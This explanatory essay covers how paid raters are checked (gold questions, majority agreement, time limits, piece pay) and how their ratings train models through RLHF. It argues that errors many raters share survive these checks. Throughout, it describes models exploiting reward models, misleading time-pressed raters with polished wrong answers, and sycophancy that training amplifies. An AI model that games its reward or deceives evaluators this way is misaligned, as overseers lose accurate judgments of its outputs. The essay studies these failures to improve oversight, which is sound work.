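# Annotation quality checks built for careless workers and the AI models trained against them

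## How paid raters are checked and how their ratings train a model

Data annotation is the work of labeling data so that a machine can learn from the labels. Much of it consists of naming what a photograph shows or transcribing a recording. Language models added another kind, in which people judge what a model has written and the developer trains the model further on their judgments. Companies still hire for this work in 2026. DataAnnotation, a recruiting firm, lists comparing AI outputs and flagging factual errors among the tasks on its own *Frequently Asked Questions* page.

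A rater, a person paid to judge or compare outputs, might open a batch of 30 items. The first item shows a prompt asking about a long magazine article, followed by two answers from an AI model. The rater has three minutes to mark the better answer. The fee is a dollar or two, whether the rater spends forty seconds or the full three minutes. The company already knows the right answers to three items in the batch, but the rater cannot tell which three.

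The batch is a composite based on three real sources. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes the usual unit of preference data as a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The hidden items follow *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, an engineering post from the company Qure.ai, whose annotators work through batches of 30 audio recordings that include 3 test recordings. The post compares the test recordings to mystery shoppers, who lead shop assistants to serve everyone well because any customer might be the inspector.

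### Four ways to police a rater

People who buy labels cannot see how much thought a rater gives each one, and checking every label would cost about as much as producing it again. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it cannot observe. Four practices address this problem, and they work against guessing.

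A gold question is an item with a known answer that the buyer mixes into the work to test the rater. It exposes people who guess and saves the buyer the cost of reviewing everything. In *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, by the large labeling company Appen, the buyer sets a minimum accuracy, and contributors who fall below it lose access to the job. The buyer can also hide which items were tests so that contributors don't share the answers. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) used 11,290 different tests to discourage memorizing. Workers checked 58 image descriptions per task, including 3 tests in random positions. One test paired the words "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress.

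Nobody who looks at the picture gets that question wrong, so it also serves as an attention check, an item so easy that only raters who are not reading should miss it. Other attention checks are unrelated to the task. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) gives the example "What is the third word on this page?" and notes that a worker can easily spot such a question, pass it, and still do the real work badly. Liu and colleagues therefore say that a gold question should resemble the ordinary items and have a certain answer, because when people split evenly on an item, nobody can tell a considered choice from a random one. According to Appen's guide, when contributors miss or contest many test questions, the questions themselves may be at fault, and the buyer can disable them or mark them as valid and keep them.

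An agreement check compares several raters' answers to the same item and treats disagreement as a sign of error. It prevents one person's mistake or guess from deciding the label, and it saves the cost of writing gold questions. *How to check Tolokers*, a guide for buyers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, describes giving the same task to five people. If three or more choose the same answer, the buyer assumes it is correct. The share of a worker's answers that match the majority determines the worker's skill rating and access to further tasks. Toloka's *Majority vote* calls a match "indirect confirmation" and recommends the rule to buyers who cannot regularly add new control tasks, the platform's term for gold questions.

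A lower time limit catches people who answer faster than they could have read. Toloka's guide gives the example of a task that needs at least 15 seconds, where anyone who submits three of ten assignments faster than that is suspended. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) assumed a slow reading speed of 200 words a minute and failed participants who spent less than 70% of the resulting time, so a 600-word text would need at least 126 seconds. An upper limit keeps abandoned jobs from sitting blocked. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a job whose time ran out went to another worker, according to the documentation page *HIT attributes*. (Amazon closed the marketplace on 30 September 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).) An upper limit also caps the time a careful rater can spend checking an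 answer.

Per-item pay is a fixed payment for each completed item, however long it takes. The buyer knows the price per label in advance, and slower raters earn less per hour. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) paid $0.40 for a set of video questions with an expected working time of 150 seconds, or $9.60 an hour. A worker who takes twice as long earns $4.80 an hour, and one who takes half as long earns $19.20. Because this rewards haste, buyers have to use the other three practices to guard against it.

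### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such ratings to train a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text and fine-tunes it on good examples until it answers questions. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output.

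First, the policy writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters mark which answer they prefer.

Next the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It gives every answer a single number, a score $r$, and in the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer the first:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

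Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, a one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Then comes the training of the policy itself. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring text becomes more probable. Raters take no part in this step, because asking them about every output would cost too much. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Lambert derives what the training would reach if it ran to perfection under that penalty:

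$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the starting model gave that answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely at the start and $\beta$ is 0.5, an answer that scores one point higher ends up $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, regardless of why it scored higher.

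Finally, the new policy produces new outputs, and raters judge those. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers of production systems usually repeat this sequence and keep updating the preference data and reward models. According to Lambert, data collection for Meta's Llama 2 had 14 stages.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward answers that a program has verified, without a rater, and AI models supply some of the preference labels that people once gave. Some methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the recorded choices, which still set the direction of training.

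### True quality, approval and predicted approval

Wen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "the reward," and the differences matter for nearly everything that follows.

True quality is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a working program. Establishing it may take several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. Rater approval is the judgment raters make under real working conditions, including a time limit. Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate of that judgment, the only one of the three that RLHF optimizes directly.

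"Gold" can mean different things in these experiments. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a gold label records whether an answer is correct. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the "gold" score comes from a larger reward model that stands in for human labelers. Such an experiment can show a policy drifting away from what the larger model scores highly, but it cannot show that people mistake wrong answers for correct ones.

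When training pushes predicted approval up and true quality does not follow, rater approval can go either way:

| Output | True quality | Rater approval | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | high | high | high |
| Fools the reward model only | low | low | high |
| Fools the rater too | low | high | high |

Lambert's example of the middle row is a policy that repeats rare tokens (fragments of words) because they happen to raise the score. A person would reject such text at once. The failure is comparatively mild because a new round of ratings would mark the text down, and the next reward model could learn from those ratings. An example of the bottom row would be an answer about the magazine article that quotes two real sentences, leaves out the third that contradicts them, and confidently draws a false conclusion. A rater with three minutes may well approve it. Another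 round of ratings from the same kind of rater would then train the next reward model to score such answers highly.

Wen and colleagues observe that outputs of this second sort should also be harder to find through training. The policy receives the reward model's score and never the human verdict, so a trick that raises the score must also happen to work on people. Some tricks should do both, because the reward model learned from people's choices. If raters are susceptible to rhetoric, a model that predicts their choices well will score rhetoric highly.

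### What the checks test and what adapts

All four practices are aimed at the rater. The worker they have in view is careless: someone who guesses, rushes or answers by a fixed pattern to save effort. Cai and Li's model of a rater makes the assumption explicit. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first answer, a rater with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

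A rater with $\eta = 0$ chooses between the answers at random, while one with $\eta = 1$ chooses as the population does, which Cai and Li call a perfect annotator. That is reasonable for questions of taste. But if 80% of people prefer a false answer to a true one, the perfect annotator picks the false answer 80% of the time, and the formula does not count this as an error.

Careless workers adapt their effort, but they don't change the items they label. In Liu and colleagues' theory, a worker who faces a fixed pass mark saves effort until the quality of the work is close to the mark. A photograph stays the same however many people mislabel it. In RLHF, the policy produces the items, and training on the ratings changes the policy so that whatever raters approve becomes more common.

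The policy does not need to know that raters exist, or intend anything, for this to happen. Best-of-n, the simplest form of optimization, draws $n$ outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The model does not change, but the outputs that are kept contain more of whatever raises the score, including errors that look right.

The questions are whether checks that catch careless raters miss the errors that careful raters share, and whether trained models come to exploit those errors. Each question needs its own evidence. Evidence for the first would be raters who pass the checks, follow their instructions and still approve the same wrong outputs. If such errors mostly disappear once the buyer removes the careless raters, the existing checks are adequate and the worry is misplaced.

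Rising approval is weak evidence for the second half of the claim, because approval also rises when a model's answers improve. A better test has people judge outputs from before and after training, then compares the change in their approval with the change in correctness. If approval rises much more than correctness, that supports the claim, as does a rise in the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct. Wen and colleagues compute that rate on questions the model gets wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions it fails cannot produce the difference. A flat or falling false approval rate would count against the claim, as would trained outputs that score well with the reward model but that raters reject. It would also help to compare the model with one that had similar training without the raters' approval as its target, because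 any training that makes text more fluent could make its mistakes harder to see.

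## What crowdsourcing studies found the checks can catch

Careless work was common enough on crowdsourcing platforms to explain why buyers checked for it. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) collected 207 survey responses from Mechanical Turk workers and dropped 59, more than a quarter, as spam or incomplete. Every respondent needed an approval rate of at least 97%, meaning earlier buyers had accepted nearly all their work. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* reports on 564 workers, all with the platform's highest rating and paid more than $22 an hour. Of these, 126 (22.3%) failed at least one attention check.

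The 22.3% figure probably overstates the problem. Most of the failures (94) came from an "honesty check", which asked people to confirm that they had paid enough attention and counted anything short of "strongly agree" as a failure. This check would fail a careful worker who chose "agree" and pass a practised spammer who knew to choose "strongly agree". Only 31 people failed on statements such as "I would rather eat a piece of fruit than a piece of paper", and 27 finished implausibly fast. By those two checks alone, between 5% and 10% of the platform's best-rated workers were not paying attention.

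Researchers usually attributed careless work to money. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff (2011), in *Managing the Quality of Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, wrote that many workers appeared to spam tasks to raise their hourly wage. They added that workers may also know less about a topic than an expert does, a separate problem that paying attention does not fix. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, describe spammers who always pick the same answer, repeat a pattern, or guess at random. All three types are detectable because they answer without regard to the item.

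### Gold questions

Suppose a buyer mixes ten gold questions into a job, each with two possible answers, and keeps anyone who gets at least eight right. If a rater answers each question correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

For a guesser, $p$ is one half and the sum comes to 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. The same formula gives the chances of better raters:

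| How often the rater is right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% |

A ten-question test separates guessers from good raters very well but is much less useful for raters in between. With twenty questions and a pass mark of sixteen, a guesser's chance of passing falls to 0.6%, but a rater who is right only 70% of the time still passes about 24% of the time.

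If 200 of 1,000 applicants guess, the other 800 are right 95% of the time, and everyone labels the same number of items, then 14% of the labels are wrong without a test. After the ten-question test, about 11 guessers and 791 careful raters remain, and the error rate drops to 5.6%. Careful raters make nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors, so a longer test of the same kind would remove few more errors.

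Guessers can, however, do much better than chance if they notice that one answer is usually right and favor it. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, studied this with workers who judged whether products matched a shopper's search. Three of the four researchers worked for CrowdFlower, a company that sold labeling with built-in gold questions. For the search "iphone", a phone counted as "Matching" and a phone case as "Not Matching", and two other labels covered spam and off-topic results. Workers earned 20 cents for 25 judgments. They had to complete 20 gold items as training before starting, and then got five more for every 20 ordinary ones. The system explained each mistake, warned workers whose accuracy fell too low, and blocked them if it stayed low. Of the 255 people who opened the job, 149 did the training, and 33 of those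 failed it.

The correct answer was "Not Matching" for about 83% of the test items, so a worker who always gave that answer would usually be right. Le and colleagues ran five versions of the job that differed only in the mix of correct answers among the gold questions. "Not Matching" was correct for 84% of the gold questions in one version, similar to the test items, and for 47% in another. With the pass mark from the example above, a worker who always answered "Not Matching" would pass the 84% version about 79% of the time and the 47% version about 4% of the time.

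The balanced version produced the best majority vote, with 87.67% of items correct, compared with 85% for the lopsided version. Individual workers were more accurate with lopsided gold questions (79%) than with balanced ones (75%), because those who learned to favor the common label were usually right. The gain of five points over mindless answering is modest. Every version contained gold questions, so the experiment shows which mix works better but not how much gold questions add.

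Le and colleagues distinguished "unethical workers", who answer as many questions as quickly as they can, from "ethical" ones who misread what the buyer wants. The blocking rule was meant for cheats, but it could detect only a low score, which Le and colleagues took as a sign of an unethical worker. The explanations were meant to correct misreadings. Gold questions with explanations can therefore also correct some honest errors, including ones that many workers share, such as the belief that a phone case is a good result for "iphone". However, the buyer has to know about the misunderstanding beforehand and write a question that exposes it.

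Writing enough such questions by hand is slow. In 2011 Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold, a method in which software makes new gold questions by altering items that already have reliable labels. For example, if everyone agrees that a search result is the right phone, the software can replace it with a phone case, and the new item has a known answer. Liu and colleagues describe a person auditing earlier data to decide which alterations to make. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, credit the method with supplying more gold questions without raising the cost of the data. The planted errors are still ones that somebody has already noticed and can describe.

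Hettiachchi and colleagues tested "visible gold", where workers learn right after answering a question that it was a test and how they did. Workers drew boxes around every face in 140 photographs, each containing between 1 and 14 faces. The score for each face was the area where the worker's box overlapped the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, and a missed face scored zero. All the workers had already qualified for this kind of task, and the researchers removed only three as obvious spammers. Even so, accuracy fell steadily as the number of faces rose. In this experiment, the same qualified workers paid less attention to crowded photographs than to easy ones.

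The average score was 73.7 out of 100 without gold questions and 75.5 with visible gold. None of the other remedies the researchers first tried improved on the baseline. Splitting a crowded photograph into smaller jobs did not help, and passing it from one worker to the next lowered the score to 55.6. A refined version of visible gold, which adjusted how often it tested workers and based warnings and bonuses on the results, raised accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline. These are real gains, made by competent workers on errors they recognize as soon as someone points to the missing face.

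Le and colleagues warned that repeat workers could learn to recognize gold items, so buyers already knew that a fixed check becomes less effective once someone adapts to it.

### Agreement and the error table

Agreement checks work well when raters make errors independently. If five such raters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But Le and colleagues note that workers may agree because the label is correct, because they share a cultural bias, because the question is ambiguous, or because they are cheating or colluding. Ba and colleagues add that spammers who favor one answer can raise kappa, a standard statistic that measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance. If three of five raters always click the first option, they agree perfectly and outvote the two careful raters whenever the second option is right.

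Dawid and Skene had published a better method than counting votes in 1979, long before crowdsourcing platforms existed and with errors in patient records in mind. In their model every item has a true label, and a share $p_j$ of all items has the true label $j$. Each worker $k$ has an error table. The entry $\pi^{(k)}_{jl}$ is the probability that this worker answers $l$ when the truth is $j$. A perfect worker has ones along the diagonal of the table and zeros elsewhere. A spammer has the same numbers in every row, because the spammer's answer does not depend on the truth. When $K$ workers have given an item the labels $l_1, \dots, l_K$, the probability that its true label is $j$ is

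$$P(j \mid l_1, \dots, l_K) \;\propto\; p_j \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi^{(k)}_{j\,l_k}$$

Multiplying the workers' probabilities together is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Knowing that one worker got a "suitable" page wrong must not make it any more likely that the next worker did too.

At the start, nobody knows the error tables or the true labels. The usual procedure, expectation-maximization, begins with provisional answers, often the majority vote. It fills in each worker's table by counting how often their labels differ from those answers. It then uses the tables to revise the answers, giving more weight to workers whose labels are more informative, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

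An error table holds more than an error rate does, and Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang used this in 2010 to separate a worker's bias from plain error. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes the kind of job where it matters. Advertisers wanted a program, within days, that would keep their ads off unsuitable pages, and one pharmaceutical firm wanted to avoid anything that discussed swine flu. Suppose that 20 of 100 pages are unsuitable, and compare a very strict worker with a spammer who calls every page suitable:

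| True label | Strict worker marks as unsuitable | Spammer marks as unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unsuitable pages | 20 | 0 |
| 80 suitable pages | 32 | 0 |

The strict worker makes 32 mistakes and the spammer 20, so a buyer who ranked them by error rate would dismiss the wrong one. When the strict worker calls a page suitable, it certainly is. When the same worker calls a page unsuitable, the probability that it is unsuitable rises from 20% to 38%. If three equally strict workers call it unsuitable and their errors are independent, the probability reaches 80%. The spammer's answers leave the probability at 20%, however many the buyer collects.

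Le and colleagues report that Ipeirotis and his coauthors weighted each worker by past errors on gold questions in a task of sorting movies by rating. This raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%, cutting wrong labels from 50 in a thousand to 2. Snow and colleagues, who evaluated non-expert labels for language tasks in 2008, also hid the gold answers from workers and used them afterwards to estimate how often each worker was wrong.

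The movie result is about the strongest evidence for these checks. It should hold wherever errors are scattered or specific to one worker, because scattered errors cancel out and one worker's bias shows up in that worker's table. But if three workers misjudge the same pages for the same reason, their combined labels are little more useful than one worker's.

### Speed and pay

The evidence for time checks is weaker. Some researchers had used average completion time to confirm their judgment that a worker was untrustworthy. Ba and colleagues object that people can do good work in relatively little time, and they treat speed only as a supporting sign of spamming. Hettiachchi and colleagues' measurements support them. Workers with visible gold averaged 168 seconds per task and scored 75.5, while workers promised a bonus averaged 243 seconds and scored 59.5.

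In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, people who failed the time check were more likely to fail the logic check too, but the correlation was only 0.14, so finishing early explained little of why people missed obvious statements.

A minimum time is also easy to meet without working if workers know about it. Workers told Huang and colleagues that they often wait and do other things until the time has passed. The rule still stops a script, or a person, from submitting hundreds of answers in a few minutes.

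Early crowdsourcing researchers asked whether higher pay led to better labels. In 2009 Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk that varied the pay. Workers who were paid more did more work, but the quality was no better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by the first number one sees. Workers with higher pay also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others and tried no harder.

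Mason and Watts found that the method of payment mattered more than the amount. A piece rate pays workers for each unit of work, while a quota pays them only when they finish a set amount. The quota produced better work for less money. Per-item pay is a piece rate, so on this evidence it was a poor choice for a buyer who cared about quality.

Later experiments complicated the finding. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of a reward for good performance did not, on its own, affect quality or effort. But when the reward changed between two similar tasks done in a row, quality and effort rose or fell with it, as anchoring would predict. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues ran randomized experiments for *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* and found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest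 that these results may differ because the early studies used fairly easy tasks, and pay can only improve work that gets better with more time or effort.

But their own attempts to pay for effort failed. When they paid for each photograph according to its number of faces, the score fell from 73.7 to 69.1. When they offered a low base payment and a bonus for each correctly marked face, it fell to 59.5, perhaps because workers did not want to do extra work for money that was not guaranteed. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 73% of workers said that a bonus would make them try harder and 49% said the same of higher ordinary pay, but some added that they had to trust the buyer to pay the bonus. Very high pay attracted spammers, and careful workers then hurried to finish as many items as they could before the spammers took them all.

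Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes a study in which Horton, Chen and Shaw compared many incentives. Workers in the control group gave an average of 2.08 correct answers. Appeals to social motives had no measurable effect. One of the two most effective schemes penalized workers for disagreeing with others, and it added almost half a correct answer per worker. The other, the Bayesian Truth Serum, generally rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

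Penalizing disagreement improves the labels when most disagreement comes from workers who aren't trying, but it also punishes workers who notice what others missed. In this experiment, the first effect was clearly larger.

### A careless worker for the age of preference data

Most of this research dates from when workers labeled photographs, search results and short texts. In 2025, Liu and colleagues updated the theory for people who compare AI answers. They cite estimates that noise often makes up more than 20% of the labels in real preference datasets, and they point out that gold questions are harder to find for these comparisons because reasonable people can prefer different answers.

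Their model has a company and a rater. The company first announces a contract with a base wage and a bonus for anyone who passes a test based on $n$ gold questions. The rater then chooses a level of commitment, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. More commitment improves the chance of the bonus but takes more effort, and each further improvement takes more extra effort than the last. The company never observes $\theta$, so it estimates $\theta$ by finding the value that would make the rater's gold answers most probable. It pays the bonus if that estimate is high enough.

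Liu and colleagues give two versions of what commitment means when a rater compares two answers. One is Cai and Li's formula with commitment in place of attentiveness, so that an uncommitted rater labels at random. The other version puts $\theta$ into the Bradley-Terry model, where it multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\,(r_A - r_B)}}$$

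If answer A is two points better, a fully committed rater picks it 88% of the time, a half-committed rater 73%, and an uncommitted rater chooses at random. In both versions, a rater can go wrong only by failing to apply the population's judgment.

The main theorem concerns how much the company loses because it cannot see effort. A careful rater will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck, and since people generally dislike risk, the company has to pay something extra to make the contract acceptable. More gold questions reduce the element of luck. In ordinary statistics the chance of misjudging somebody who is safely above the pass mark falls exponentially as the test gets longer. Raters in the model ease off toward the mark as the test gets more precise, though, and in the simplest case they settle at a distance of roughly $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ above it. The loss then shrinks only in proportion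 to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Increasing the number of gold questions from 25 to 100 divides the loss by about 2.4, ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of gold questions, up to a hundred, and warn that raters can attack a set that is too small. They also consider paying raters in proportion to their gold answers instead of setting a pass mark. The loss then falls faster, in proportion to $1/n$, but the company has less control over how much effort raters choose to make.

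The two rules for gold questions come from the model. The answer should be highly certain, and the question should have the same format as the ordinary items, because raters who could spot a test would save their effort for it.

To find such questions at scale, Liu and colleagues use a reward model. For each pair of answers the reward model gives a probability $\hat p$ that people would prefer the first, and the certainty of the pair is

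$$c = 2\,\left|\tfrac{1}{2} - \hat p\right|$$

A pair with $\hat p = 0.5$ scores 0 and a pair with $\hat p = 0.99$ scores 0.98. The company uses the highest-scoring pairs as gold questions, optionally after human experts narrow the selection. On most of the six preference datasets that Liu and colleagues tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on the highest-scoring tenth of pairs.

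They then ran an experiment with 90 raters from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Each rater saw nine pairs of AI answers to risky requests and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine were gold questions. Half the raters got ordinary-looking ones that the reward model had picked, with an estimated probability above 0.9999. The other half got the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the question as an attention check and told them which response to select. Everyone earned £1, plus £0.50 for getting both gold questions right. Accuracy on the other seven pairs was as follows:

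| Type of gold question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Raters who passed the checks did better work in both halves of the experiment, and the ordinary-looking questions separated good work from bad more sharply. This agrees with the theory and with the older complaint that workers can spot an obvious attention check. But the 11-point gap is small, less than one question out of seven per person, and each half had only 45 raters.

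The instructed questions may also have been at a disadvantage. One was a request for ways to make a former partner feel bad on social media. Its added sentence told raters to select the response that supplied the advice, although the task was to pick the safer one, so a rater who concentrated on the task would have failed the check. Liu and colleagues also say that ordinary-looking gold questions influence raters' behavior more strongly. To show this, they would need to compare the average accuracy of all 45 raters in one half with that of all 45 in the other, because the gap only shows how well each kind of question sorts people who have already done the work.

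Even the raters who failed were right more than 80% of the time, well above chance. One reason is that the seven ordinary pairs were easy too. Liu and colleagues kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 0.9, so they could use accuracy to measure quality. In one pair, one response suggested hiding weapons in a car exhaust to get them past customs, and the other advised against smuggling. People who get that pair wrong probably haven't read it, so "commitment" is a sensible name for what separates good raters from bad on such items.

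The model extends this to preference data in general. Liu and colleagues write in an appendix that in a proper model, more effort should always push the rater toward the correct answer. This expresses mathematically the old assumption about careless workers, that more effort would have improved any faulty label. They make one exception for controversial questions, where a correct answer is hard to define, and they exclude these from the test by requiring high certainty. One of their examples is a choice between two similar short histories of the bed, which is a matter of taste, so leaving it out does not weaken a gold set.

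The rule also leaves out hard questions that have a right answer. If an answer about a long article contains a subtle mistake and half of the careful raters miss it, the reward model trained on their choices should put the pair near 0.5, so the pair will never become a gold question. Commercial practice has moved in a similar direction. Google's patent filing *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a gold set that draws on workers' own responses, weighted by how accurate those workers are, and drops any item that proves "too subjective". A rater can answer every question selected this way correctly and still do no better than chance on the hard ones.

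High certainty does not guarantee a true answer either, because it is the reward model's estimate of what people will prefer. If 99 of 100 raters prefer a false answer and the reward model has learned to predict that preference, the pair's certainty is 0.98, the same as if the answer were true. Unless an expert removes the pair, it can become a gold question, and the one rater who noticed the mistake loses the bonus.

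## Why errors that raters share survive the checks and attract a trained model

If 99 of 100 raters prefer a false answer, that answer can become the key to a gold question. Few errors are that lopsided, but the case against the checks requires only a blind spot (a class of bad outputs that most raters approve even when they work as instructed) and a training process that makes approved outputs more common.

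### One bad answer in a hundred

Take again the rater who has three minutes to judge an answer about a magazine article, and suppose the rater marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Some of the model's answers are polished but wrong, like the earlier example that left out a contradicting sentence. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and it rests on these assumptions:

- 1% of the model's answers are polished but wrong, and each rater approves such an answer 95% of the time.
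- On every other answer, each rater is wrong 20% of the time.
- Raters do not confer. Given the type of answer, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely.
- The buyer draws 50 gold items at random from the model's answers before training, and an expert supplies the correct key.
- The reward model predicts rater approval accurately, and no other answer scores as high as the polished wrong ones.

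The chance that the 50 gold items include no polished wrong answer is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. In that case the test doesn't measure how raters handle these answers. To be 95% sure of including at least one, the buyer would need 299 gold items. Even then, one such item would help little, because a rater who misses one item in a 50-item test loses only 2% of the score and still passes any ordinary mark.

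Liu and colleagues recommend choosing gold items for their certainty, which could make the problem worse. Applied to approval, their certainty measure is 0.90 for the polished wrong answers and 0.60 for the others, so the buyer would pick the polished wrong answers first. Without an expert's answer key, raters would then score better on the test by approving them.

The agreement check does what it should on ordinary answers. With three raters and an independent error rate of 20%, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

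$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

So voting cuts the error from 20% to about 10%. For the polished wrong answers, the same calculation starts from 95%:

$$3 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.05 + 0.95^3 \approx 0.993$$

Voting raises the false approval rate from 95% to about 99%. The raters are unanimous on 86% of these answers, compared with 52% of the others, so a buyer who treats disagreement as a sign of error would trust the worst labels most. Dawid and Skene's error table doesn't help, because it assumes that errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and these errors also depend on the kind of wrong answer.

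The raters' shared blind spot would hardly matter for a fixed collection of answers. About 11% of the majority labels would be wrong, and the blind spot would account for only one percentage point of that. A buyer of photograph labels could reasonably accept that.

Now suppose the developer uses best-of-n. Since the polished wrong answers score highest, the developer keeps one whenever at least one turns up among the $n$ draws:

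$$P(\text{polished wrong answer}) = 1 - 0.99^n$$

That is about 47% for best-of-64 and 92% for best-of-256. The raters are as careful as before and the model has learned nothing new, so selection alone has made a rare error common.

The assumption about scores partly follows from the other numbers. Raters approve a correct ordinary answer 80% of the time and a polished wrong one 95% of the time, so a score that accurately predicts approval will be higher for the wrong one. The remaining assumption is that no correct answer is so clear that raters approve it more than 95% of the time.

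Selection also changes which raters look reliable. Imagine a rater who is never fooled and works with two ordinary raters. Under a majority rule like Toloka's, the results would be:

| | Before selection | After best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of polished wrong answers | 1% | 47% |
| Ordinary rater's agreement with the majority | 84% | 89% |
| Perfect rater's agreement with the majority | 95% | 55% |
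| Wrong majority labels from three ordinary raters | 11% | 53% |

Before selection the perfect rater has the better record. Afterwards that rater looks barely better than someone who guesses, and might lose access to the work. (The table assumes that ordinary raters remain right 80% of the time on the remaining answers.)

Fresh gold items would expose the problem. If the buyer drew 50 new ones after best-of-64 selection and an expert wrote the key, about 24 would be polished wrong answers, and many ordinary raters would fail. The weakness depends on the gold set staying fixed while the outputs change. *EvoRS* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, whose accuracy on a fixed set of outputs does not ensure that their scores remain informative as the policy changes. But the buyer would also have to trust the new test, because a buyer who followed Appen's advice on widely missed questions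 without consulting the expert could disable the items that exposed the problem.

### How deep a rater is paid to look

The example takes the 95% approval rate as given. Some of it may come from what raters do not know, and some from how buyers pay them. The explanation based on pay is an argument about incentives, not a measured result.

Suppose raters earn $1 per answer. A rater can catch every kind of error the gold items cover, such as an answer about the wrong person, in one minute. Finding the omitted sentence requires going back to the article, which brings the total to three minutes. A rater who stops after one minute earns $60 an hour, and one who always looks for omissions earns $20. If the gold items contain no omissions, both pass the test equally often. Raters therefore earn the most by checking just enough to pass, and the test doesn't penalize them for missing errors that take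 longer to find.

With a two-minute limit, even a rater willing to work for $20 an hour could not check for omissions.

The argument assumes that deeper checks take longer, that raters learn roughly what the gold items test, that the buyer does not inspect the work in any other way, and that raters care mainly about hourly earnings. Raters need not calculate any of this, because if thorough raters earn a third as much as quick ones, some will leave and others will speed up, and those who remain will tend to check only what the gold items test. Raters who take pride in the work may ignore the incentive, and how many do is an empirical question.

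In Liu and colleagues' model, raters also reduce their effort toward the minimum needed to pass. The model represents effort as a single quantity, so anyone who works hard enough for the gold items also works hard enough for the rest. In this case, two raters can have the same gold score even though only one of them would notice the missing sentence.

This part of a blind spot should shrink if the buyer includes omissions among the gold items and pays raters for the time it takes to find them. These changes would help little where raters don't know enough to recognize an error, however long they look. Adding more gold items without omissions wouldn't help in either case.

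### When training amplifies a shared preference

Best-of-n only selects among answers, whereas training a policy changes the probability of every answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such training makes a bad behavior more common. They study sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, but their main theorem applies to any behavior that an observer could mark as present or absent in an answer.

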